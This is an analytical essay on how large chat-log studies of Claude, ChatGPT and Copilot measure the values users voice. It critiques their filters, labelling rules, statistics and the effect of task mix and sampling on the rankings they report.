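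Researchers could check for echoes by counting how often users voice a value only after it is mentioned in the assistant's reply or a pasted document. This would show how many voiced values might be echoes, though users also repeat words because they agree with them. An experiment that randomly varied the assistant's wording would directly measure its effect on the values users voice.

People who don't mention a value because a norm already covers it tend to mention it when someone breaks the norm. If an assistant suggests a campsite beside an unfenced lake, parents will probably mention safety more often than parents who were offered a site beside a fenced lake. Logs contain many such mistakes, and each can reveal a value that the user had taken for granted. But if the assistant suggests only safe places, parents may never mention safety, and the logs won't show how much they care about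 it.

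## What the large chat-log studies found about users' values

Testing several of these predictions requires logs that link each person's conversations, which the large published studies don't have. Their totals can still show which values users voice most often and whether that differs between tasks. The most detailed count of users' values comes from Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their paper is mainly about the values Claude expresses, so readers have to pick out the results about users.

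### From 700,000 conversations to 139,000

The researchers randomly sampled 700,000 conversations held on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between February 18 and 25, 2025. A small Claude model then rated how much subjective judgment each task required, from level 1 to level 4. Asking for the capital of France is at level 1 because the answer is verifiable. Debugging a function is at level 2 because the function has to work but can be fixed in more than one way. Planning two weeks in Italy is at level 3, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is at level 4. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations at levels 3 and 4, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with the model in 97.8% of cases about whether the task belonged at level 3 or above.

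This filter selects conversations by task, but a user can voice a value while asking a factual question. Someone might write, "Do I need a visa for Japan? I like to do things by the book." The question has a definite answer, so the filter would probably remove the conversation, including the user's remark about following rules.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the remaining conversations and listed the values each user explicitly expressed, or wrote "none". The researchers told it to skip requests for technical help that contained no value judgment, as well as value-laden text that users had pasted in for editing but hadn't written themselves. The second rule should keep out some values that came from job advertisements and style guides.

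Claude needs the option of writing "none" when a conversation doesn't show what a user values. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that if Claude must make a judgment about every conversation, it will make one even without evidence. For example, if asked for each user's attitude toward running, it might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still.

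The model found values in 45.1% of the conversations it read, or about 139,000. Nobody searched the 391,790 conversations that the filter had removed from the original 700,000. The share for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if none of the removed conversations contained a voiced value, to 76%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably much closer to 20%, since people checking a fact or fixing a bug have little reason to say what they care about.

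The paper also reports that human values were present in 64.3% of conversations. This higher figure comes from a separate step, in which the model judged how Claude had responded to values that the user "expresses or strongly implies". The two figures differ by about 59,000 conversations. Because counting implied values makes such a large difference, 45.1% is the better figure for voiced values.

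### The ten most common values

The model found 2,483 distinct values, with an average of 1.48 mentions per conversation. More than half the conversations had none, so the rest averaged about 3.3. The percentages in the second column below come from the paper, and the other percentages are calculated from those.

| Value | Share of subjective conversations | Share of those with any voiced value | Approximate number |
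|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11,700 |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | 5.8% | 8,000 |
| Clarity | 2.2% | 4.9% | 6,800 |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4,600 |
| Directness | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4,600 |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4,600 |
| Clear communication | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4,300 |
| Accuracy | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4,300 |
| Simplicity | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4,000 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3,100 |

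Nearly everything on this list is a quality someone could want in a document or a piece of code. Family, faith, security and tradition are missing. We would expect this if tasks largely determine which values users voice, because people mostly bring an assistant work to do. But a population that cared deeply about good workmanship could produce the same list.

The list also covers only a small part of what users voiced. Even authenticity appears in one in 26 subjective conversations. Of the 148 value mentions per 100 conversations, about 18 are of the ten listed values, and the other 2,473 values make up the rest, almost 90%.

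The exact order means little, because it depends on how finely the model divided similar values. For example, "clarity" and "clear communication" are separate entries. Combined, they would appear in 2.2% to 3.6% of conversations, depending on how often they occur together, and could rank above efficiency. The researchers sorted Claude's values into broader groups but reported users' values one by one. To protect privacy, they also removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so there must be more than 2,483 user values, and the missing ones may include some of the most personal.

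Users may have picked up some of these words from Claude. In about 43% of the conversations where a user voiced authenticity, the model also found authenticity in Claude's replies. For professionalism, the figure was 69%. Some overlap would occur by chance, since Claude showed professionalism in 23% of all the subjective conversations. Huang and colleagues often assume that the user's values came first, because the user writes first and Claude is there to help. But their method didn't record the order, so these totals cannot show how often users were repeating values Claude had already expressed.

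### Software and fiction

The clearest contrast between tasks is in the label "no values", which the model gave to 70.3% of software conversations but only 12.1% of creative writing ones. In a separate sample from February 27 to March 6, with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 65.4% and 10.5%, and conversations with Claude 3 Opus showed a similar gap. These figures cover only subjective conversations. The filter should have removed most routine debugging, where people probably voice even fewer values, so the gap across all conversations may be wider. The label is too loose for these figures to measure how often users voice values, but that looseness can't easily explain so large a gap.

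The paper links some less common values to particular tasks. "Rule-breaking", "deception" and "unrestricted expression" came up overwhelmingly when users tried to get around Claude's safeguards. "Self-improvement", "honesty" and "physical attractiveness" often came up when Claude tried to change how a user saw a problem, mostly in conversations about mental health and relationships. The task may bring out the value, or people who hold the value may choose the task, since someone who enjoys breaking rules is more likely to try to get around Claude's safeguards.

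Claude was unusually likely both to resist "creative freedom" and to support it strongly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the response depends on context. Users may invoke creative freedom to get violent content, or because they want a more fulfilling career. We can learn little about what either group wants by counting them together.

### Testing whether a value goes with a task

Suppose users voice authenticity in 90 out of 1,000 conversations about cover letters. To know whether that is a lot, a researcher needs to know how often they voice it elsewhere. These figures are invented:

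| | Authenticity voiced | Not voiced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Other tasks | 310 | 8,690 | 9,000 |
| All tasks | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Huang and colleagues measure such associations with the *adjusted residual*, the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

$$z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}}$$

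Here $O$ is the observed count, 90, and $E$ is the count we would expect if the value and the task were unrelated. The share of all conversations in which users voice authenticity, $p_v$, is 0.04, so we would expect 40 cases among 1,000 cover letters. The task's share of all conversations, $p_t$, is 0.1. The residual is therefore (90 − 40) / √(40 × 0.96 × 0.9), or about 8.5.

If a value and a task are unrelated, the residual usually falls between −2 and 2. But anyone who tests thousands of values against a task will find some large residuals by chance. Huang and colleagues tested 3,307 of Claude's values, so they raised the significance threshold to 4.33.

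The residual also grows with the amount of data. With a tenth as many conversations and the same proportions, the residual for cover letters would be 2.7, below the threshold. With 308,210 conversations, it would be 47. A large residual is good evidence that some association exists, but a poor measure of its strength.

A larger residual therefore doesn't always mean a stronger association. If the same 10,000 conversations include 400 about wedding speeches, and users voice family in 16 of those and 84 of the others, they are 4.6 times as likely to voice it in a wedding speech as elsewhere, but the residual is only 6.2. Authenticity is only 2.6 times as likely in cover letters as elsewhere, yet its residual is 8.5, because both the value and the task are more common. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude's "historical accuracy" is more strongly associated with discussions of controversial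 events than "creative collaboration" is with science fiction, because the residuals are 24.55 and 20.73. Those two scores alone don't establish that.

Another problem arises if a table counts mentions of values and leaves out conversations that have none. For example, 1,000 conversations about software might contain 300 mentions, 30 of them of efficiency, while 1,000 conversations about letters contain 1,500 mentions, 60 of them of efficiency. Users would voice efficiency half as often when working on software, but it would make up 10% of the mentions there and only 4% in letters, so the residual for software would be 4.35, just above the threshold. A high residual can therefore mean that efficiency makes up a larger share of the few values programmers voice, even when they voice it less often than other people do.

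The published residuals link tasks to Claude's values, and users' values to Claude's values and responses, but they don't link users' values to tasks. The researchers could have reported that link, because the privacy rules let them combine two attributes at a time. They must have combined these two to calculate how much users' values vary across tasks.

### How steady the top three values are

Huang and colleagues write that efficiency, clarity and authenticity "remain consistent across tasks". They base this on the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If users voiced a value at the same rate in every task, its coefficient would be 0. The coefficients were 1.97 for efficiency, 2.03 for clarity and 2.28 for authenticity, so each value's standard deviation across tasks was about twice its mean.

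Taken at face value, that is a lot of variation. If users voiced a value at one fixed rate in a fifth of all tasks and never in the rest, its coefficient of variation would be 2. The researchers may mean that these three values are steady compared with other values, but few readers would expect "consistent" to describe such a pattern.

Some of the variation may come from having too few conversations per task. The researchers sorted the conversations into 6,745 narrow tasks, which they grouped into 458 broader ones and then into 30. The narrow tasks average 46 conversations each. If users voiced efficiency in 2.6% of conversations on every task, a task of that size would have about 1.2 such conversations on average, but by chance some would have none and others three or four.

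If every task has $n$ conversations and the same true rate $p$, chance alone produces a coefficient of variation of about √((1 − p)/(np)) across tasks. The table compares this value with the reported figures.

| | Efficiency (2.6%) | Clarity (2.2%) | Authenticity (3.8%) | A value voiced in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, 10 conversations per task | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Chance alone, 46 per task | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
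| Chance alone, 10,000 per task | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Reported | 1.97 | 2.03 | 2.28 | |

Chance explains almost none of the reported variation if the researchers used the 30 broadest tasks, which average about 10,000 conversations each, but a good deal more if they used the narrow tasks. For tasks of 46 conversations each, removing the variation due to chance leaves about 1.8 for efficiency, 1.8 for clarity and 2.2 for authenticity. (The calculation subtracts variances, which are the squares of these figures.) A few tasks are probably very common and many are rare. The rare tasks would add more chance variation, and if most tasks had about 10 conversations, chance could account for all the variation in efficiency and clarity.

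Two other features of the data could raise the coefficients. If the researchers compared counts instead of rates, a value would seem to vary across tasks simply because some tasks have more conversations. Anthropic says its log-analysis tool omits any overlap between two groups of conversations that involves too few users. If the 2025 study followed a similar rule and treated the missing overlaps as zeros, many small tasks would seem to lack a value that a few users had voiced.

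Huang and colleagues also report that the most common values vary least across contexts. Chance would create this pattern even if every value were equally steady, because the rates of rarely voiced values fluctuate more in small samples. As the last column shows, a value voiced in 0.1% of conversations would score 4.7 in tasks of 46 conversations by chance alone.

Authenticity doesn't follow the pattern. It is the most common of the three values, so chance alone should make it look the steadiest, but it has the highest coefficient. Whichever row of the table is most accurate, authenticity appears to depend on the task more than efficiency or clarity does. This would make sense if users want to sound like themselves in a cover letter but don't care about this in a spreadsheet.

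### What the 2026 study adds

In July 2026 Matt Kearney and colleagues published Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, which draws on 309,815 subjective conversations. They sampled equally from three Claude models and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

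The 2025 study had let a model name values in its own words. Kearney and colleagues instead merged the 3,307 values found in Claude's earlier responses into a list of 339, and had a Claude model mark each one as present or absent, first on Claude's side of the conversation and then on the user's. A fixed list avoids counting "clarity" and "clear communication" as separate values when they mean the same thing. But this list came from Claude's responses, so it may lack values that only users voice. A list can also lead a model to find more values, much as survey respondents named security more often when they saw it among the options. Totals from the two studies would therefore be hard to compare.

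Kearney and colleagues compared Claude's values across models and languages, controlling statistically for the task, the topic and the user's values. Without these controls, if Hindi speakers mostly wanted birthday messages and Russian speakers mostly wanted code reviews, Claude would probably sound warmer in Hindi even if it treated the same request the same way in both languages. After the adjustment, Claude still leaned toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and toward rigor in English and Russian.

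The researchers had good reason to take this precaution, because the 2025 study had found that Claude's values depend heavily on the task. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice. Any comparison of the values that Hindi and Russian speakers voice calls for the same caution.

The need to control for the task doesn't show that users' values depend on it. Even if users voiced the same values in a code review and a birthday message, Claude might respond to the two differently, and the researchers would still have to adjust for the task. The adjustment also doesn't show how much of the variation the task explained. The study's four scales for Claude's values, such as warmth versus rigor, capture about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. The other 85% isn't a measure of the task's effect, because the controls had already removed whatever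 task-related variation they captured.

Controlling for users' values could also hide part of a real difference between languages, because Claude's replies can influence the values users express. For example, a warm reply in Hindi might lead someone to say that kindness matters to them, and the analysis would treat that value as if it came before the reply. The effect may be small, but ruling it out would require looking only at what users wrote before Claude's first reply.

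Anthropic's article doesn't break down users' values by task, although the labels needed to do so exist. Each language makes up a twentieth of the sample regardless of how many people use it, so the researchers would have to weight the languages by actual use before using overall totals to describe typical users.

### Evidence from other logs

Studies of other logs are more relevant to users' values, but most of them address a slightly different question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for conflicts between values from different parts of Schwartz's circle, for example when a promotion would mean moving away from an ailing parent. They found such a conflict in 25% of requests for personal advice.

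These conversations should be especially informative, because people tend to notice their values when two of them conflict. But only 92 of the 10,000 requests sought advice, so the 25% figure is based on about 23 conflicts and has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. Finding 1,000 such conflicts at that rate would take more than 400,000 requests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also measured which values a request involves, not which values the user voices. A user can describe a promotion and an ailing parent without saying that ambition or loyalty matters to them.

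Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, drew realistic questions from WildChat and another public log, LMSYS-Chat. A language model removed questions that were unclear or had factual answers. It then separated requests where the user had already chosen a goal and only wanted help achieving it, such as shortening a product title, from requests where values determine what the answer should be, such as choosing a care home.

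Yao and colleagues kept only the open questions and put them to people they had recruited in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so their results describe those participants, not the people who first typed the questions. Separating open questions from other requests would still be useful for studying users. Someone who asks for clarity while polishing a title is specifying a result they have already chosen. When a user mentions family while comparing care homes, that is probably better evidence of what matters to them, because they are giving a reason for a choice.

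Another way to reduce the effect of task mix is to study a service with only one main use. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) analyzed 16,908 sessions with a career-counseling chatbot from February and March 2024. Differences between users of such a service are less likely to arise because some write software and others write fiction. The tasks still varied, covering work, education and administrative matters. Sessions averaged about two user messages, which left users little room to explain what they cared about. Users could also start with a ready-made prompt, in which case the first message, and any value it expressed, came from the chatbot's developers.

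## Which tasks the logs contain, and whose

People bring almost any task to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, whereas they use a career-counseling chatbot mostly for one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published figures on what their users ask for. These figures seldom cover values, but they show each task's share of use, and any count of the values an assistant voices depends on those shares. The shares differ between products, and within one product they vary by hour, device and year.

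### Work and private life

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one user message from each. Work accounted for 47% of messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later. Work messages still grew, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. If people voiced a value only in work messages, and in a constant share of them, the number of messages voicing it each day would have more than tripled over the year, while its share of all messages would have fallen by about 43%.

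OpenAI publishes the Signals series, which draws on a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. In September 2026, practical guidance (which includes how-to advice and tutoring) made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% in this series, which begins in July 2024.

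The difference between the 2025 study's 27% and the newer 32.2% may not mean that people went back to using ChatGPT for work, because the two series disagree even about the same months. For mid-2025, the study put seeking information at 24% of messages and Signals puts it at about 18%, although both use the same instructions for classifying messages. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each conversation, so a quick lookup counted as much as a long discussion. If Signals draws from all messages, long discussions count for more, which may be one reason for the gap. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that an earlier release of Signals showed work use declining steadily through December 2025.

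Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work fell only from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder. PPC Land (2026) describes the February sample as one million conversations held between February 5 and 12, on Claude.ai and through developers' direct connections to Anthropic's models.

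Work therefore seems to make up more of Claude.ai's use than ChatGPT's, but part of the difference comes from how the companies measure it. OpenAI's classifier has no category for coursework, so a student's essay usually counts as non-work. OpenAI also counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January 7 to September 25, 2025. It ranked topics without giving their shares, so its results don't show what share of conversations were about work. Technology was the most common topic, followed by work and career, then health and fitness. The most common purpose was searching for information, followed by getting advice.

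| Log | Sample | Dates | Work or personal share | Closest measure of personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | About 1.1 million messages | May 2024 to June 2025 | 27% work, June 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection, 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, Signals | 1 million messages a month | July 2024 to September 2026 | 32.2% work, September 2026 | Practical guidance, 28.1% |
| Claude.ai, March 2026 report | 1 million conversations, including developers' use | February 5 to 12, 2026 | 45% work, 42% personal, 12% coursework | |
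| Claude, June 2026 report | Daily samples | Spring 2026 | About 35% personal on weekdays, just under 50% on weekends | Guidance, 11% |
| Copilot | 37.5 million conversations | January to September 2025 | Ranks only | Advice, second of 11 purposes |

### How common personal advice is

The last column ranges from 1.9% to 28.1% because the categories differ. Requests for personal advice matter a great deal because people probably voice values like family more readily in them than in requests for help with a spreadsheet. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Including general how-to advice would add 8.5% and bring the total above 10%, but much of that advice could be about tasks like unblocking a sink.

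In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified Claude conversations by what they produced. Of these, 11% mainly produced guidance, and more than 80% of those were personal. Personal guidance therefore made up at least 9% of all conversations, several times what ChatGPT's narrower category would suggest. Such requests made up less than 1% of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's WildChat sample.

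Estimates of how people use AI depend on the source of the data as well as on how uses are categorized. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their result with an estimate by Zao-Sanders, who collected posts and articles about AI from sites such as Reddit and concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common use. People are more likely to write a post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed their grammar, so posts don't reliably show how often either happens.

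Even a conversation's exact topic may not show whether it is for work or private life. Anthropic classified 44% of the conversations that produced plans or strategies as work and 49% as personal. The work plans were often for new businesses, and the personal ones were often travel itineraries or workout schedules. A count of values that treats planning as a single task would group users who want an efficient product launch with users who want an unhurried vacation.

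### Weekends, nights and phones

On weekends, people use Claude less for business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks, and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. This shift could affect a count of the values users voice. Suppose users voice family as a value in 10% of personal conversations and 1% of all others. If personal use is 35% on weekdays and 49% on weekends, family would appear in about 4.2% of weekday conversations and 5.4% of weekend ones, a rise of about 30% without any change in users' priorities.

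The mix of tasks also changes through the day. Recipes make up 2.3 times their average share of Claude conversations at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. Among Copilot users, religion and philosophy rank higher as topics late at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret this as a shift from productivity to inner reflection.

Philosophy may rise in the rankings at night at least partly because other topics decline. If people hold 100 conversations about philosophy every hour, and conversations about work drop from 1,000 an hour to 50 at night, philosophy overtakes work without anyone becoming more reflective. The people who use Copilot at 3 a.m. may also differ from those who use it at noon.

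Topics also differ by device. On phones, health and fitness was Copilot's top topic at every hour of the day, while on desktops work and career led from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Someone who used one assistant at a desk and another on a phone could therefore look ambitious in the first log and preoccupied with health in the second. The device is a better clue to the topic than to how much people confide. The researchers describe the phone as a confidant, but the most common kind of health conversation on phones was a search for information, and advice on personal growth and wellness reached the monthly top ten only on desktops.

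Sampling a whole week evens out differences between weekdays and weekends, but not the effects of holidays and deadlines. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Copilot conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. Huang and colleagues began their main sample on February 18, four days after the holiday, so they may have missed a rise in such conversations.

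### Whose conversations they are

The published samples leave out many people and conversations. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who hadn't logged in, anyone who had opted out of training on their messages, and deleted conversations. Some of the deleted conversations may have been among the most personal. The studies of ChatGPT and Copilot also exclude business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its data probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they omit these accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool.

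The remaining users are not representative of the public. In the ChatGPT study, adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. Among active users with recognizably gendered first names, about 80% had masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, but 48% did by June 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 has risen in almost every country.

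People in computer and mathematical occupations are overrepresented among Claude's users. They made up about 30% of respondents to an Anthropic survey, roughly their share of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. Women were only 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their conversations. That figure probably isn't a good estimate of women's share of all users, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped infrequent users.

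Chatterji and colleagues note that programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work. Technical help, which includes programming, made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025. Even so, programmers would have far more influence on a list of values drawn from Claude conversations than on one drawn from ChatGPT conversations.

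Heavy users also have more influence on the results. Someone who has 200 conversations a month is 200 times as likely to appear in a random sample of conversations as someone who has one. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew a separate sample with no more than six messages per user. Researchers counting values could set a similar limit, which would bring their results closer to describing the average user instead of the average conversation.

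Researchers outside the companies often use WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M because anyone can study the text. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a separate chatbot in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. People who agreed to this had good reason to discuss private matters, such as a failing marriage, somewhere else. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from websites where people could try out language models and compare them. Someone testing a model might ask it to plan a family reunion they don't intend to hold, in which case the wish to bring everyone together would not be their own.

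WildChat also affects what we know about private logs. To protect ChatGPT users' privacy, Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifier on WildChat, comparing its decisions with human judgments. But requests for personal advice are rare in WildChat, so a small test could easily miss the classifier's errors on them.

### Why the mix changes

The mix of tasks in a log can change because new people arrive or because existing users bring different tasks. Chatterji and colleagues could tell these apart because they knew when each user had signed up. Newer users had a higher share of non-work messages, but most of the overall shift came from a rise in that share among people who had joined earlier. Many of the same people would therefore have produced a different count of values in 2025 than in 2024, even if they voiced the same values in each task.

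Users may not have started using AI less for work. Their employers might have given them business accounts, which the study excludes. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. If so, evidence of how deeply some of them care about efficiency would be missing from ChatGPT's logs. Coding help was still only 4.6% of requests in OpenAI's newer data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

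Coding has been moving out of Claude.ai as well. Anthropic also attributes some of the recent rise in personal use to casual users who signed up from around February 2026, and some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays. In Copilot, conversations about programming became less common between January and September 2025, while those about society, culture and history became more common. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think existing users started using Copilot for more kinds of things and less technical people joined, but they don't separate the two effects.

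### Claude 3 Opus and its users

An appendix to Huang and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate of how much the task mix affects how often values appear. They compared their main sample with conversations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a new model, and Claude 3 Opus, an older one. Opus users brought an unusual mix of tasks, of which 17.2% were academic papers or other scholarly writing and 15.3% were fiction. The table shows how often the labelling model detected no values for Claude to respond to.

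| Conversations labelled "no values" | Main sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 35.7% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| Fiction | 12.1% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Software | 70.3% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

The gap between Opus and the main sample is 16.6 percentage points overall, but only 4.1 for fiction and 6.9 for software. Huang and colleagues attribute Opus's low overall figure to its heavier use for value-laden writing. The first row alone is therefore not good evidence that Opus users care more about values, or that Opus encourages people to express them.

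The overall gap comes partly from the different task mix and partly from the average gap within tasks. If the average gap within all tasks were between 4.1 and 6.9 points, the mix would account for the other 9.7 to 12.5 points, or roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is arguably a better baseline, because its conversations come from the same week as Opus's. Opus's gap with 3.7 Sonnet is 18.1 points overall but only 2.5 for fiction and 2.0 for software, so by the same reasoning, the mix would account for about 16 points.

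These estimates assume that fiction and software are typical. The researchers matched no other tasks, including academic writing, the biggest task for Opus. If the mix explained none of the gap with the main sample, the average gap in everything except fiction would have to be about 19 points. That seems unlikely, since the gap for software is 6.9 points, but the published figures don't rule it out.

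The matched tasks also differ somewhat, because the researchers grouped the tasks in each sample separately and then paired groups with similar descriptions. For example, the description of the Opus software group includes debugging, while the description of the main sample's group includes systems engineering. The appendix labels the main sample "3.5 Sonnet" in the overall comparison, but 9% of it comes from other models, including Opus.

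The Opus sample has only 9,218 subjective conversations, about 1,400 of them fiction. Software wasn't one of the two most common tasks, so it had no more conversations than fiction. The margin of error on software's 63.4% is therefore at least 2.5 points, and the 2-point difference from 3.7 Sonnet could easily be chance.

Huang and colleagues treat the gaps that remain within tasks as a sign that Opus is more "values-laden" than the other models. But Opus users had chosen an older model when a newer one was available. Novelists who did so may care more about an authentic voice than other novelists, and if so, they would express more values to any model. The label also depends on Claude's reply, so a more enthusiastic reply might make the labelling model more likely to identify values in the request. Assigning models to users at random would separate the effect of the model from the effect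 of who chooses it.

The comparison includes only conversations that passed the filter for subjective tasks, so it leaves out another effect of the task mix. The filter kept 62.1% of Opus conversations but only 44.0% of the main sample. About 50% of all Opus conversations passed the filter and were not labeled "no values", compared with 28% in the main sample.

### One product in one week

Huang and colleagues ranked users' values from one week of Claude.ai use in February 2025. Since then, coding has moved to other tools and more casual users have joined. Repeating the count today could well produce a different ranking, even if people still voiced the same values in the same tasks.

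The changes in ChatGPT's mix of tasks give an idea of how large the effect could be. Writing made up 34.1% of messages in July 2024, according to Search Engine Journal, and 21.4% by September 2026. If users voiced authenticity only when asking for help with writing, and always at the same rate, its frequency across all messages would have fallen by 37%. That drop could be mistaken for a loss of interest in authenticity, even though only the share of writing requests had changed.

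A ranking of "what users value" from one product in one week partly reflects which tasks people brought to that product. Publishing each task's share of use that week alongside the ranking would let readers see the mix of tasks behind it.

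## How labelling turns a task's requirements into a person's values

Two logs with the same mix of tasks can still give different counts of users' values, because someone has to decide which of a user's words express a value. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Claude decided this by following written instructions that favor values people state outright, and people mostly tell an assistant how they want the work to turn out.

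### What each rule removes

The filter for subjective conversations selects them by task alone. If a programmer asks for a bug fix and adds that the next person should be able to understand the code, the filter will probably remove the conversation, and with it that sign of consideration for colleagues. It would keep the same remark in a conversation about how to structure an application.

Claude then looked for what users explicitly said about their "beliefs, preferences, or intentions". This criterion excludes implied values, such as concern for poorer relatives in the reunion example. But it includes preferences, and users can easily state a preference for fewer words. Huang and colleagues themselves note that software discussions often involve judgments that reflect preferences rather than deeper values.

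Claude also skips bare requests for help. A volunteer who asks how to design a database for a refugee charity should therefore get no label if they don't say why they are doing it, even though a user who complains that a product title is too long can get three labels.

The rule against counting pasted text that other people wrote could affect many conversations. In the ChatGPT data of Chatterji and colleagues, about two-thirds of work-related writing messages ask for changes to existing text, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 Institute. But much of that text is probably the user's own, which the rule doesn't exclude. A cover letter professing a love of teamwork would count, although the applicant wrote it to please an employer. Claude also has to guess who wrote a text when the user doesn't say.

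| Rule | Example of what it removes | Example of what it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective tasks only | A wish for readable code, voiced while fixing a bug | The same wish, voiced while planning an application |
| Explicit statements only | Concern for poorer relatives | "Family bonds" |
| No bare requests for help | A volunteer's unspoken concern for refugees | "Conciseness", after a complaint about a long title |
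| No text by other people | "Integrity" in a pasted job advertisement | "Teamwork" in the user's own cover letter |

These rules protect privacy and discourage Claude from guessing at motives, but together they remove many of the purposes behind a task while keeping the user's instructions for carrying it out.

### Three labels for a product title

The WildChat conversation about artificial decorations, which Claude labelled "clarity, conciseness, efficiency", is a good test of whether a label describes the user's values or the task's requirements. The user wanted a title for a website selling artificial products, with fewer words, no duplicate words, no numbers, and a good search ranking.

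"Conciseness" is close to what the user wrote, and so is "clarity", although shoppers are the ones who need the title to be clear. "Efficiency" has less support, because the user never mentions saving time or effort. In its notes, Claude describes the user as wanting text that is "more concise and efficient", so it seems to have attributed a quality of the title to the user.

All three labels also describe the output the user asked for. Someone hired to fill an online shop could have typed the same requests without any interest in good prose. A value that nearly everyone voices in a task therefore reveals little about any one user. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all users prize clarity, and that 90% of them would ask for it when shortening a title, as would 85% of the other users. A request for clarity then raises the probability that the user prizes it from 50% to only 51%.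 If the figures for birthday messages were 30% and 5%, the same request would raise the probability to 86%.

The labels also leave out the most likely purpose of the request, which is to sell more decorations. But a labeller who wrote "commercial success" would be guessing, because the user might be an employee who earns the same however much the shop sells.

Huang and colleagues used a stricter prompt to find the values Claude states explicitly. It excludes qualities anyone would expect of an assistant, such as politeness, and text that expresses values only as far as the user's directions require. For the product-title conversation, that prompt returned "none", with a note that the assistant was mainly performing technical tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the user complained about the titles and the assistant only supplied them. Still, if the prompt for users had excluded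 qualities that almost anyone with the task would request, it would probably have removed "conciseness".

The researchers' other WildChat example involves a more personal label. A user asked for proof that foreign exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. When the assistant gave both sides, the user insisted that it was forbidden and asked for something trustworthy that a human could have written. Claude's labels were "religious conviction, Islamic law adherence". The user may well be devout, but says nothing about their own faith. The request for text that could pass as human suggests an essay or a web page, and the user might have been assigned the conclusion. If so, the labels mistake a requirement of the task for the user's religious belief, which is a more serious error than mistaking one for a preference for short titles.

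### What "authenticity" means in an advertisement, a novel and a cover letter

Authenticity, the top user value, came up most in marketing content, fiction and career materials, and could mean something different in each. A marketer may want a brand to seem genuine so that customers trust it. A novelist may want dialogue that suits a fishing village in 1890. A job applicant may want a letter that sounds like them. Only the applicant's request is clearly about being true to oneself, though they may make it just because they know recruiters dislike generic letters.

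Claude sometimes uses the word even more loosely. In the trading conversation, the user asked for something trustworthy, and Claude concluded in its notes that they valued "religious authority and authenticity", although it left authenticity out of the final list.

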